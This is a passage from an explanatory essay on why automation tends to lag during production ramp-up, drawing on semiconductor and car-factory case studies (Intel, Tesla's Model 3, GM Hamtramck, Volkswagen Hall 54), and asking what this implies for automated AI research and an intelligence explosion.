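# Why automation lags while a process is being set up, and what that implies for automated AI research

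## What is production ramp-up, and why might it matter for automated AI research?

Production ramp-up is the period between the end of a product's development and the point at which a factory makes it at full capacity. *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* (Bohn, 1994) gives the example of a semiconductor line. In its first weeks, fewer than 40 percent of the chips may work, and engineers spend much of their time finding out what is wrong with the rest. After several years, more than 80 percent typically work. According to Bohn, firms achieve this improvement with very little new equipment, by changing procedures, adjusting controls and altering the recipes for raw materials. They don't make these changes on the first day because nobody yet knows which ones are needed.

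Many people who study factories think automation comes late to this kind of work. In their view, people start a process up and debug it, and machines take over once it has become routine. This view has drawn wider interest now that AI companies are automating parts of their own research. Much research looks, at first sight, like getting something to work for the first time. If automation lags there as it is said to in factories, AI systems might speed up AI development much less than some forecasters expect.

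### Ramp-up, steady state and two kinds of automation

Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, defined ramp-up as the time between the completion of development and full use of capacity. They wrote that the firm understands its new process poorly during this time, which results in low production rates and low yields (the share of output that meets the specification). Kim, Glock and Emde (2021), in *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system*, used nearly the same definition and added that the factory moves during ramp-up from small batches to the large volumes needed to meet market demand.

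A process recipe is the written specification of how to run a process, including the temperatures, times, materials and machine settings. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) described ramp-up as the work of closing the gap between the recipe and what actually happens on the factory floor. When the gap has mostly closed, the process reaches its steady state, in which it repeats with known inputs, steps and faults. A machine in steady state still jams now and then, but the operator has seen the jam before and knows how to clear it.

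Outside the factory, "ramp-up" is an analogy. New software and new methods of training AI models also go through a period when their designers have settled on a plan but not yet made it work. Research, though, has no agreed equivalent of yield and no obvious day when full production begins. A team that gets an experiment running may use the result once and move on to a different experiment.

"Automation" also covers two different things. Dedicated automation means machines or scripts that people build to repeat a procedure they have already specified, such as a welding robot that follows a programmed path or a script that runs the same tests on a program every night. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a procedure written for each task. If a program crashes, a nightly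 script can report the crash, while an agent can read the error message, guess at the cause, edit the code and run the program again. Nearly all factory experience with automation is with the dedicated kind.

### AI research and the intelligence explosion

AI research here means all the work of producing better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it to prevent crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient, and build datasets and simulated environments for training. The two jobs overlap, and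 Toner and colleagues caution that data on how researchers divide their time is scarce. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents already do tasks such as writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

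An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems become better at improving it, and progress outpaces what human researchers could achieve. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind.

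Recent versions of the idea are more specific about the mechanism. Developers can make AI better by using more computing power or by improving the software, which includes training methods, data and model design as well as ordinary code. New chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so a feedback loop that depended on them might be slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a loop that avoids this delay, in which AI systems improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought argues that once a system can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, dramatically more capable systems could follow within months.

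How fast such a loop turns depends on what one measures. If AI lets researchers do their own work five times faster, the labour speed-up is five. The progress speed-up, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve, will usually be smaller, because progress also needs computing power, particularly for experiments, and a faster programmer does not make a training run finish sooner. An intelligence explosion requires a large and growing progress speed-up. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR found that the rate of progress in AI research at the company Anthropic roughly doubled after October 2025. An explosion would involve a much larger speed-up than that.

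### The argument

The case for expecting ramp-up to matter goes as follows.

1. Automation lags during ramp-up. People do most of the work while a process is new, and machines take over after it has settled.
2. AI research is mostly ramp-up-like. Researchers spend most of their effort on setting up and debugging things that have not worked before.
3. Work that nobody has automated limits the speed of the whole.
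4. So automating AI research would speed up progress less than its advocates expect.

Different people hold different parts of this view. The claim about factories appears clearly in the management literature. Bohn held that the level of knowledge about a process determines "whether and how it can be automated", and according to the publisher's summary of *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge*, automation without adequate knowledge "leads to disaster". Ramos and Canals, in a paper for the European Conference on Knowledge Management, extended the sequence to every domain. On their account, experts first explore a new activity manually. The organisation then works out and documents the steps, introduces checklists and decision aids, and finally automates the activity.

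The claim would be false if factories that automated heavily from the first day did as well as those that waited. Tesla's Model 3 line is the best-known attempt to automate this way. Even if the claim is true of factories, it may not carry over to AI research. The automation that Ramos and Canals describe consists of software and machines "executing explicit processes", and during ramp-up the explicit process is missing. An agent can start without one. If the lag came entirely from the need to specify a procedure in advance, a century of factory experience would be very weak evidence about agents.

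The claim that AI research is mostly ramp-up-like is about how researchers spend their time, so in principle somebody could settle it by counting hours. It would be false if most of those hours went to repetition, such as running standard evaluations, passing new data through an existing pipeline, or training the next model by the last one's recipe. But it is hard to decide what counts as new. Nearly every experiment is new in some respect, yet it may consist almost entirely of steps the team has carried out hundreds of times. Similarly, a bug may be unfamiliar even though the method of finding it is routine. Of the models of automation that Toner and colleagues laid out, the closest to this claim is the "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central however much AI takes over.

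The third step concerns bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that limit total output however much everything else improves. Computer scientists know this principle as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a computer runs when engineers speed up only one of its parts. Suppose setup and debugging take half of a project's time, and AI reduces the other half to nothing. The project then finishes in half the time, and no further improvement in the automated half will make it finish sooner. This assumes that the slow half stays as it is. The assumption fails if people freed by automation can help with the slow work, if that work can go on alongside the rest, or if researchers can avoid it, for instance by running many simple experiments instead of one that is hard to set up.

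The conclusion compares progress with what the advocates expect, and some expect a great deal. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In the most explosive model that Toner and colleagues described, AI at first makes research perhaps 20 percent more productive, and later ten, a hundred and a thousand times more productive. A lag during ramp-up would be a reason to doubt such numbers only if the people who expect them have not already allowed for it. Progress could also fall short for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or software improvements that get harder to find, and the conclusion would then be true even though the argument from ramp-up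 was bad.

### "Cannot", "later" and "does not pay"

If people do most of the work on a new production line, it could mean that machines cannot do it, that machines will do it later, or that machines could do it now but the firm would lose money. These explanations are easy to confuse because all three fit the same observation, but they have quite different consequences for AI research.

"Cannot" is the strongest claim. It is true of dedicated automation almost by definition, because a machine built to repeat a specified procedure has no way of handling a fault that nobody foresaw. Whether it is also true of AI agents depends on what abilities they lack. Toner and colleagues mention that AI may keep struggling with "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or give no clear sign of success. If so, AI research would move only as fast as people could do those tasks.

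"Later" can mean later in the life of one process or later in the history of AI. Bohn had the first meaning in mind, where knowledge about a process accumulates until there is enough to automate it. How much this delay matters depends on how long the process lasts. A factory that runs a line for ten years and needs people for only the first year loses little, but if a research team needs six weeks to get an experiment working and drops it a week later, this sort of automation arrives when there is almost nothing left to automate. In the second meaning, a better model does the setting up itself. People who expect an explosion usually have this in mind when they grant that some tasks are hard to automate today. They think faster progress will soon produce systems that can do those tasks too.

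A firm may be able to program a robot for a job and still prefer not to, because the job will change next month and the programming costs more than the wages it saves. In Terwiesch and Xu's mathematical model, a firm can do best by delaying changes to its process recipe even when the changes themselves are free, because any change makes some of what the workers have just learned obsolete. They count increases in automation among these changes, so a firm that could automate early may do better to wait. An agent that needs no special programming for each job would change at least some of the costs of automating early, which could change the firm's decision.

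The difference matters a lot for Good's idea, because his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and finding out why a new process fails is surely one. If machines can never do that work, nobody will build an ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion never starts. If they become able to do it later, Good's reasoning still holds once they do, and only the date and the pace of progress until then remain in dispute.

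## What makes a new production process hard to get working?

A new process usually fails for reasons that nobody knows yet, so a large part of ramp-up is finding out what they are. Many studies of this work come from semiconductor plants, or fabs, which make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The process takes more than a hundred steps, such as coating, etching and baking. According to Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, many of these steps rest on know-how rather than science, and engineers can't easily reproduce them on different equipment or in another building. Steps that work separately may also interfere with each other. The steps for one area of the plant are called a module, and a manager at one fab told Appleyard and her colleagues that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve".

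Low yield is expensive because a fab pays to process its bad chips as well as its good ones. Each good chip costs the processing cost per chip divided by the yield. For memory chips in the early 1990s, Appleyard and colleagues put the processing cost at about $15 a chip. A good chip then costs $18.75 at a yield of 80 percent and $37.50 at 40 percent. They applied this calculation to the actual yields of eight new memory-chip processes and found that one early producer with a poor yield was paying almost $14 more per good chip than the best producer in the group. Firms that entered the market late lost even more, because the price of a new memory chip falls steeply after its launch, so firms start production with processes they don't yet understand.

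### Learning curves

Economists and engineers have long described improvement in factories with a learning curve, in which the cost per unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. If the first unit costs $100 and the reduction is 20 percent, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found that the reduction averaged 20 percent.

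Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, objected that the curve, read literally, treats learning as a black box in which a firm can learn faster only by producing more. He cited a collection of more than a hundred studies in which unit costs after output doubled ranged from 55 to 108 percent of their earlier level, so in some cases costs rose with experience. If repetition were enough, results would hardly vary so much, even between plants of the same company.

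Lapré distinguished between learning from experience and learning from deliberate work, such as experiments and improvement projects. Even learning from experience may depend on more than repetition. Two studies, one of bomber aircraft and one of steel cord for tyres, compared three measures of experience: total output, time since the start, and the highest rate of output so far. In both, the highest rate of output explained improvement best. Perhaps this is because a plant that tries to produce faster than it ever has meets new problems and has to solve them.

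### Experiments compete with production

Deliberate learning uses machine time that could go to making products for sale. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models a firm that divides limited capacity between production and experiments. Experiments reduce output now but raise yield later. The firm also chooses how fast to run the line, and the selling price determines how much revenue it loses when it experiments instead of producing. Terwiesch and Bohn solved the model with dynamic programming, which accounts for each decision's effect on later profits as well as immediate ones.

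Experiments are hard to time because product prices are usually highest during ramp-up, when the firm most needs to learn. An hour of machine time is worth most in the first weeks, so experiments cost most then. But improvements are also worth more the earlier engineers find them, because each one raises the yield of everything the line makes afterwards. An improvement found in the last week of production is nearly worthless.

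The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the real model. A line can process 1,000 chips a week, and the product will sell for ten weeks. Yield starts at 40 percent. Each week that the firm devotes entirely to experiments raises yield by 10 percentage points but produces nothing to sell. In the last column, a chip sells for $20 in the first week, and the price falls by $1 each week after that.

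| Weeks of experiments at the start | Yield afterwards | Good chips in ten weeks | Revenue with falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4,000 | $62,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 4,500 | $67,500 |
| 2 | 60% | 4,800 | $69,600 |
| 3 | 70% | 4,900 | $68,600 |
| 4 | 80% | 4,800 | $64,800 |

If the price stayed constant, the firm should experiment for three weeks. With a falling price it should stop after two, because in a third week it would give up sales at $18 to gain extra sales at lower prices. If it ran three weeks of experiments at the end instead of the beginning, it would make only 2,800 good chips, because production would end before it could use what it had learnt.

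Terwiesch and Bohn also considered managers who misunderstand where learning comes from. In the example, a manager who believed that production alone raises yield would skip the experiments and finish with 4,000 chips instead of 4,900. Running the line faster to make up for low yield is another tempting mistake, because greater speed causes more defects in the model. If the line yields 60 percent at 1,000 chips a week but only 45 percent at 1,200, speeding it up reduces output from 600 good chips a week to 540.

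Under some conditions, the model's best policy is for the firm to use all its capacity for experiments at first, selling nothing, and then to stop experimenting and only produce. Bohn and Lapré write in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* that real fabs follow a milder version, in which they start a new process with only experiments, reduce them to a quota of perhaps 5 percent of production, and end them near the end of the product's life. Bohn and Terwiesch (1999) write in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that cost figures understate the value of a better yield when capacity is short, because each bad chip takes the place of a good one that the firm could have sold.

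### How noise hides an improvement

In the example above, every week of experiments taught the firm something, but real experiments often give the wrong answer. Fabs typically test a change with a split lot, in which engineers treat some of the wafers in a batch by the new method and the rest by the old one, then compare the yields. But wafers also differ for unrelated reasons, such as stray particles or small drifts in temperature. This variation is called noise.

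Bohn (1995), in *The impact of process noise on VLSI process improvement*, measured how much noise limits what engineers can learn from experiments on VLSI chips (chips with very large numbers of transistors). He took detailed yield data from five fabs and simulated the same controlled experiment in each by repeatedly sampling that fab's data. He then estimated how often engineers would reach the wrong conclusion, and found that some experiments were "little better than coin flipping". Noise was high in all but the best fabs. Depending on the case, it removed between 10 percent and more than 100 percent of what an experiment could in theory have taught. A loss above 100 percent implies that engineers who acted on the result would, on average, make the process worse.

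For example, suppose that yields of individual wafers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a new method raises the average by one point. According to Bohn and Lapré, one point can be worth millions of dollars a month to a fab. Engineers test the new method on 14 wafers and keep 10 on the old one. If the wafers vary independently, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about four points, four times the real improvement, so the better method will look worse about 40 percent of the time.

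The obvious remedy is to test more wafers, but the number needed grows with the square of the noise divided by the effect. A standard approximation for comparing two groups of equal size is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where n is the number of wafers in each group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true improvement. With that many wafers, engineers have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the change does nothing. To detect an improvement of five points when σ is 10, they need 16 × 4 = 64 wafers in each group, or 128 in all. For an improvement of one point they need 1,600 in each group. That is 3,200 wafers, or about 133 batches of 24. Bohn and Lapré describe a development project with a quota of seven experimental batches a week, which would need 19 weeks for this one test. Bohn found standard statistical methods either expensive or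 ineffective against such high noise. The same arithmetic applies to any noisy experiment, including those in AI training.

Engineers can avoid some of this by measuring sooner. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a fault in layer 10 of a chip with 30 layers, where each layer takes two days. If engineers split a batch just before layer 10 and test the finished chips, they wait 42 days for a result that includes noise from every layer. If they can measure the relevant electrical property straight after layer 10, they get an answer in a few days with much less noise. *Use of a by-wafer yield model for improved signal to noise* (Patterson, 2003) describes another way to reduce noise. A fab sets aside part of each wafer for test structures that show how much yield it is losing to random defects, and engineers then remove that loss from the comparison.

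These methods require some prior understanding of the process. To stop after layer 10, engineers must know what to measure there and be confident that the change won't cause trouble in a later layer. A team at the start of ramp-up often lacks this understanding and needs experiments to gain it, but it can't run good experiments without understanding the process.

### Engineering work and the move to another plant

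Hatch and Mowery (1998) analyzed semiconductor yields in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and reduce costs, rather than as a by-product of volume. According to Lapré's account of their results, both total output and the amount of engineering work done so far explained the improvement in yield in more mature processes. In the early stages of manufacturing, only the engineering work did, which suggests that a firm can't get through ramp-up just by producing as much as possible.

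The kinds of defect may explain the difference. Appleyard and colleagues distinguish defects caused by unwanted particles from parametric defects, which occur when a step goes outside its physical tolerances. Parametric defects are a bigger problem in new processes, whose settings engineers understand less well. Somebody has to work out which setting is wrong and what it should be, because making more chips with the wrong setting won't correct it.

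Hatch and Mowery's evidence is observational, so fabs with more engineers on a new process may also have had better managers or equipment. Appleyard and colleagues report that large differences between firms remained after the statistical analysis. Still, the contrast between early and mature processes is hard to explain if engineering effort is only a sign of a well-run company, because a well-run company should do well at both stages.

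Engineers are also scarce. Hatch and Mowery found that when a fab introduced a new process, it moved engineers off older processes to debug the new one, which disrupted learning on the older ones. A difficult ramp-up can therefore reduce the output of products that were already running well.

Some of what engineers learn holds only in the place where they learnt it. Hatch and Mowery found that when a chipmaker moves a process from its development plant to a manufacturing plant, it in effect loses part of its knowledge. Firms lost less if they had a dedicated development plant, put it close to the manufacturing plant and used the same equipment in both. Bohn and Lapré describe a similar problem at Bekaert, a Belgian maker of steel wire, where results from the central laboratory on average slowed learning in the factories because the laboratory was too unlike full-scale production. Staff on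 one Bekaert line learnt very effectively from their own experiments, but the three other lines that the company set up to repeat that success struggled.

Appleyard and colleagues followed two chip companies, under invented names, as each introduced a new process. Supreme Technologies attempted a process in which about 90 percent of the steps were new, compared with 50 to 55 percent in a typical new process. Its development plant had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait their turn. Less than six months before the transfer began, the company also switched the factory that would receive the process, and the new factory used wafers of a different diameter. The project ran about a year late.

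Multiplex Electronics tried to keep at least 70 percent of the steps and equipment the same from one generation to the next. It developed each process in a plant large enough for early commercial production, which exposed problems that appear only at higher volumes. Before the process moved to a larger factory, production staff from that factory spent six months to a year at the development site. They also received a large binder of specifications with a section on patterns of failure. Comparing two companies that make different products can't establish which of these practices mattered, but the contrast fits Hatch and Mowery's statistics.

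### "Copy exactly"

Intel went further than most companies in preserving what its development engineers had learnt. Around 1991 it adopted a policy called "copy exactly", under which a new factory reproduces the development plant's process and equipment and changes nothing until yields are high at full volume. At the workshop behind the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery said that the copying included the length of the pipes. Keeping the length the same is the safe choice when engineers don't know whether it matters, and Mowery described the copying as an admission that nobody fully understood the process.

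The policy means turning down real improvements. Terwiesch and Xu quote an equipment supplier who said that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business" because of it. Their model explains why a firm might accept this. The firm can put effort into learning to run its present recipe, or it can change the recipe. Knowledge follows a simple rule:

growth in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × recipe change

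Here *a* measures how easy the process is to learn, and *b* measures how much a change disrupts it. More knowledge raises yield, with diminishing returns. A change in the recipe lowers the cost of processing each unit, but yield drops until engineers have learned the new recipe.

The same change raises the cost of a good chip much more early on, when yield is low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new machine cuts the cost of processing a chip from $15 to $13.50 but at first lowers yield by 15 points. Early on, at a yield of 40 percent, the cost of a good chip rises 44 percent, from $37.50 to $54. Later, at a yield of 80 percent, it rises 11 percent, from $18.75 to $20.77, and the firm soon recovers the loss. In one of Terwiesch and Xu's own numerical examples, a firm that starts with little knowledge makes no changes in the first part of the product's life. It then changes the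 recipe quickly, and stops near the end, when too little time remains to profit from further changes.

They found that a firm benefits from freezing the process at first when it starts out knowing little about the process, when the process is hard to improve, and when small changes disrupt it badly. A freeze also helps when the product will sell only for a short time or when demand rises steeply, because low yield would then make the firm miss the best period for sales. If none of these conditions holds, the firm does better to start changing the process immediately.

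Intel's experience is consistent with the model. Terwiesch and Xu compared its last ramp-up before the policy, for chips with features one micron wide, with a later one at half a micron. Yields had previously dropped after the transfer from the development plant, but under the policy the factories carried on from the yields that plant had reached. In a review titled *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998), an Intel engineer, also blamed uncontrolled engineering changes for limiting output at one micron and reported better results in three later generations. But both are before-and-after comparisons, one written at Intel and the other done with some funding from the Intel Foundation. The ramp-ups were several years apart, and Intel had presumably learnt other things in the meantime. Most of its competitors knew about the policy and preferred to change their processes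 faster.

Terwiesch and Xu also analysed a pilot plant, which develops a process but sells nothing. A temporary drop in yield loses no sales, so only the state of the process on launch day matters. In this version of the model, the best policy is to learn and to change the recipe at steady rates throughout, without freezing it. A research team is more like a pilot plant than a factory with customers waiting, so the argument for holding back changes may not apply to it.

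### What the studies leave out

None of these studies directly compares automated with manual work during ramp-up. Terwiesch and Xu treat automation like any other process change and don't estimate its effect separately. Hatch and Mowery relate yields to engineering effort, and Bohn relates the value of experiments to noise. Neither result shows whether a more automated fab would have reached a good yield sooner.

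It isn't obvious whether automation speeds up or slows down the work of getting a new chip process running well. Automated equipment might reduce noise by treating every wafer the same way, which would make experiments more informative, but it would also add machinery that engineers have to debug. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long similar plants took to reach a given yield when starting up the same process with different amounts of automation. They would also need to distinguish machines that make the product from tools that help find faults. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, advertises methods for raising yield that use AI and machine learning, according to *Quality and Me (Part I)*, a manufacturing consultant's memoir (Baudin, 2025). Such tools automate part of the engineers' search for the causes of faults, and a study that counted only robots on the production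 line would miss them.

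## What happened when factories automated before the process was stable?

Several carmakers have heavily automated new production lines from the first day, and the best-known attempts went badly. Most of the trouble came in final assembly, where seats, wiring, glass, wheels and engines go into a painted body. The evidence consists mostly of case histories.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla started making the Model 3, its first car for the mass market, in July 2017. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had long argued for factories with no people in the production process, and he planned to be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of that year. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla made 260 in the third quarter and 2,425 in the fourth. Tesla lowered its goal for the end of March 2018 to 2,500 a week and reached 2,020. In April, Musk wrote on Twitter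 that "excessive automation" had been his mistake.

Tesla's worst problems were in a few places. Tesla (2018) told shareholders in May that the battery module line had been the main bottleneck for months. The company had returned portions of that line, part of the materials-handling system, and two steps of final assembly to fully or partly manual work. Korosec reported that Musk also said the company had scrapped a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" because it didn't work.

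Musk described another example in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). A robot with a vision system was supposed to glue fibreglass mats to the top of the battery pack. It often failed to pick up a mat or misplaced it, and each failure stopped the line. Musk eventually asked whether the car needed the mats. Engineers tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and removed the part. Tesla had paid for a complicated machine, and for engineers to keep it running day and night, to install a part the car didn't need. A worker placing the mats by hand would also have been wasting effort, but Tesla could have stopped that the same afternoon at almost no cost.

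General assembly was the last big obstacle. In August, Tesla (2018) explained that it had designed its assembly line around hundreds of robotic lifters that bring components to the cars. The lifters broke down often, and they stood so close together that the line was hard to fix. Tesla therefore built a second, simpler line, laid out like the one for its older models. With both running, it reached 5,000 cars a week around the end of June, half a year late. A second line adds capacity however the work is done, so this doesn't prove that people were faster than the lifters. Tesla said quality and production cost were roughly equal on the two lines.

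To explain the delay, Musk told CBS that Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once instead of in stages, and he told investors that it could have designed the Model 3 to be much easier to make. Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein, put more of the blame on the robots. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes at length their view that a carmaker should get the process right before bringing in robots, as the best Japanese companies do. Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot" by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018) adds their main technical point, that a robot can tighten a bolt to exactly the same force every time but won't detect that the bolt doesn't quite fit.

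The two analysts also argued that the robots would cost more than they saved. If final assembly takes ten hours of labour per car and robots take over half of it, the saving at $30 an hour is $150, but about $100 of that goes on a skilled engineer to look after the robots. Bernstein estimated that the automation cost an extra $4,000 for each car of yearly capacity, or about $570 per car over seven years of production. On these figures, the automation would lose Tesla more than $500 per car even if the robots worked perfectly, so waiting for the process to settle would not have helped. Tesla's finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, disputed the premise and told investors that equipment costs per car would be well below those of most competitors.

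Most of Tesla's automation did work. The company told shareholders that body welding and the production of motors and inverters had gone very well. On the May call, Musk said that the almost entirely automated body shop could already make more than 3,000 cars a week, and that a fully automated section of the battery module line had reached the same rate. Tesla had good reason to defend its spending to investors, but it was specific about which automation had worked and admitted in the same documents which had failed.

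Tesla described the return to manual work as temporary, but its best-known later automation involved changing the car to suit the machines, rather than waiting for the process to settle and then giving the same tasks to robots. *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens's history of automation at Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, describes Tesla's "gigacasting", in which a huge press casts a large section of the car's underbody in one piece. This replaces hundreds of smaller parts that robots used to weld together, so it reduces the need for robots more than for workers. In 2023 Tesla also patented an "unboxed" process that would eliminate much of the traditional assembly line, though Jürgens found little evidence yet of what such methods cost or save. Tesla was more cautious with its Solar Roof, a roof made of solar tiles. In August 2018 it said it was simplifying production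 and installation before spending heavily on automation.

### General Motors, Volkswagen and Fiat

A generation earlier, in 1985, General Motors opened an assembly plant at Hamtramck, in Detroit. The plant cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automatic guided vehicles, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (Morris, 2018) quotes an account of the start-up from *Comeback*, a 1994 book by the journalists Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White. The guided vehicles wandered off course, and the painting robots sprayed each other. Whenever one welding machine stopped, the entire line stopped, and workers waited for the robot contractor's technicians. Ingrassia and White blamed GM for installing everything at once, with no spare equipment to keep cars moving while engineers debugged the robots.

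Installing everything at once is risky because one machine's failure can stop all the others. If 100 machines stand in a row with no stock of half-finished cars between them, the line runs only when every machine is working. If each works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, the line runs only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). If each works 99.9 percent of the time, the line runs about 90 percent of the time. A failure rate that would be a minor nuisance in one machine can therefore cripple a long line, and new machines are least reliable during ramp-up.

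Lean Blog (2016) recounts that Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, warned GM against combining untested automation with a new workforce at Hamtramck. A warning given beforehand is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, but Uchikawa named two causes, and the plant's recovery doesn't show how much each one mattered. Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, recalled in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved output, though he gave more credit to involving the employees. Between 1986 and 1991 productivity rose by 65 percent and faults per vehicle fell by 73 percent, while the company also redesigned its cars to be easier to build. The bumper system of the Cadillac Seville, for example, went from 217 fasteners in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model.

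In 1983 Volkswagen opened Hall 54 in Wolfsburg to assemble the Golf. Machines did 25 percent of final assembly there, when the world average was below 5 percent. Heßler (2014), in *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung*, describes robots that fitted drive belts, bent brake lines, and installed the engine, battery and spare wheel. Volkswagen needed about 4,000 workers, down from 5,000. It trained 85 line supervisors for a year and a half to diagnose faults, and another 130 people maintained the equipment.

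The line stopped constantly. One of the engineers responsible said the robots worked only if every part fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and parts from the press and body shops often didn't. If a screw had a bad thread, a robot drove it in anyway. A sensor then turned on a red light and stopped the process, and somebody had to work out what was wrong. Production engineers began calling the place "Hölle 54", or Hell 54. Heßler concludes that the robots of the time could not make decisions from experience, such as whether a screw was usable or why a step had failed. AI agents are supposed to be able to do something like this.

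Jürgens puts more weight on the planners' underestimate of how many models and options Volkswagen would soon sell. Robots made up only 2.5 percent of the automated equipment in Hall 54. Much of the rest was long rows of transfer machines, which pass a car from one fixed operation to the next. Within a few years, the company had to rebuild much of the system. Waiting a year for the Golf's assembly to settle would have prevented some breakdowns, but this problem got worse as production went on because the variety of cars kept growing.

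When Volkswagen abandoned the Hall 54 concept in 1997, it installed parallel lines with more robots than before, and automation rose slightly, to about a third of assembly steps. Heßler mentions a similar disappointment at Fiat's highly automated plant in Cassino, Italy. Assembly was too complex for the machines, the line stood still too often, and productivity and quality were lower than Fiat had expected.

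### Bad timing or hard tasks?

All these companies automated early and chose final assembly, the hardest part of a car factory to automate, so either choice could have caused the failures. Jürgens gives figures for the share of production steps that machines performed around 1990, years after the companies had learnt to use robots.

| | Pressing | Body | Paint | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
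| Japanese carmakers' most automated lines, 1993 | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average American plant, 1989 | no figure | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

Assembly remained less automated than the body shop even after companies had made the same cars for a few years, which suggests that timing was not the main obstacle. At Wolfsburg, the automated share of assembly has stayed near 30 percent since the 1990s, while the body shop's share went above 90 percent. Assembly involves limp cables and hoses, awkward angles inside the body, and parts that vary from car to car, whereas a body shop handles rigid sheets of steel that arrive in fixed positions.

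Tesla automated both body welding and final assembly for its new Model 3 from the start, in the same factory and under the same managers. The body shop reached its planned speed much sooner than final assembly did. Carmakers already had decades of experience with welding robots, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether welding was easier to automate or just more familiar.

Toyota tested automation more deliberately. Facing a shortage of workers in the late 1980s, it automated assembly at its Tahara plant and improved working conditions and the organisation of work at a second plant, Kyushu. According to Jürgens, Toyota considered Kyushu a success but judged Tahara a failure and dismantled most of the automation there. Few companies understood car assembly better than Toyota, so ignorance of the process probably doesn't explain Tahara's failure.

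Another problem is that journalists and historians write about Hamtramck and Hall 54 because they failed so visibly, and rarely write about a body shop that starts up on schedule with hundreds of robots. Four or five cases chosen this way don't show how often early automation goes wrong. They are better evidence of how it goes wrong, and the accounts are fairly consistent that small faults stopped whole lines and that the machines couldn't handle parts that varied slightly.

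### The same machines with different engineers

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied a larger sample in *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986). He compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan, together more than half of those installed in the two countries. These systems are groups of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic transport, and they can switch from one metal part to another by changing programs.

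| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop the system | 2.5 to 3 years | 1.25 to 1.75 years |
| Kinds of part made per system | 10 | 93 |
| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Share of available time in use, over two shifts | 52% | 84% |
| Systems that ran with nobody present | 0 | 18 |

The systems were of similar size and used similar machines. Jaikumar attributed the difference to management and to the people around the machines. More than 40 percent of the workforce in the Japanese companies were engineers with degrees, compared with 8 percent in the American ones. Small Japanese teams also stayed with a system after installing it and kept correcting its faults until it could run by itself.

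These systems cut rigid metal, so clumsy robot hands can't explain why the American ones did badly. The comparison is observational, and Japanese and American companies differed in many other ways, including what they made and how long their employees stayed. But it counts against a simple rule that firms should automate late. The Japanese companies got complex automation running in about half the time the American companies took, and constantly introduced new parts on it, by assigning many skilled people to the ramp-up. Jaikumar's results therefore support early automation in factories, but they give little reason to expect that automation to debug itself.

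### Automation from the first day

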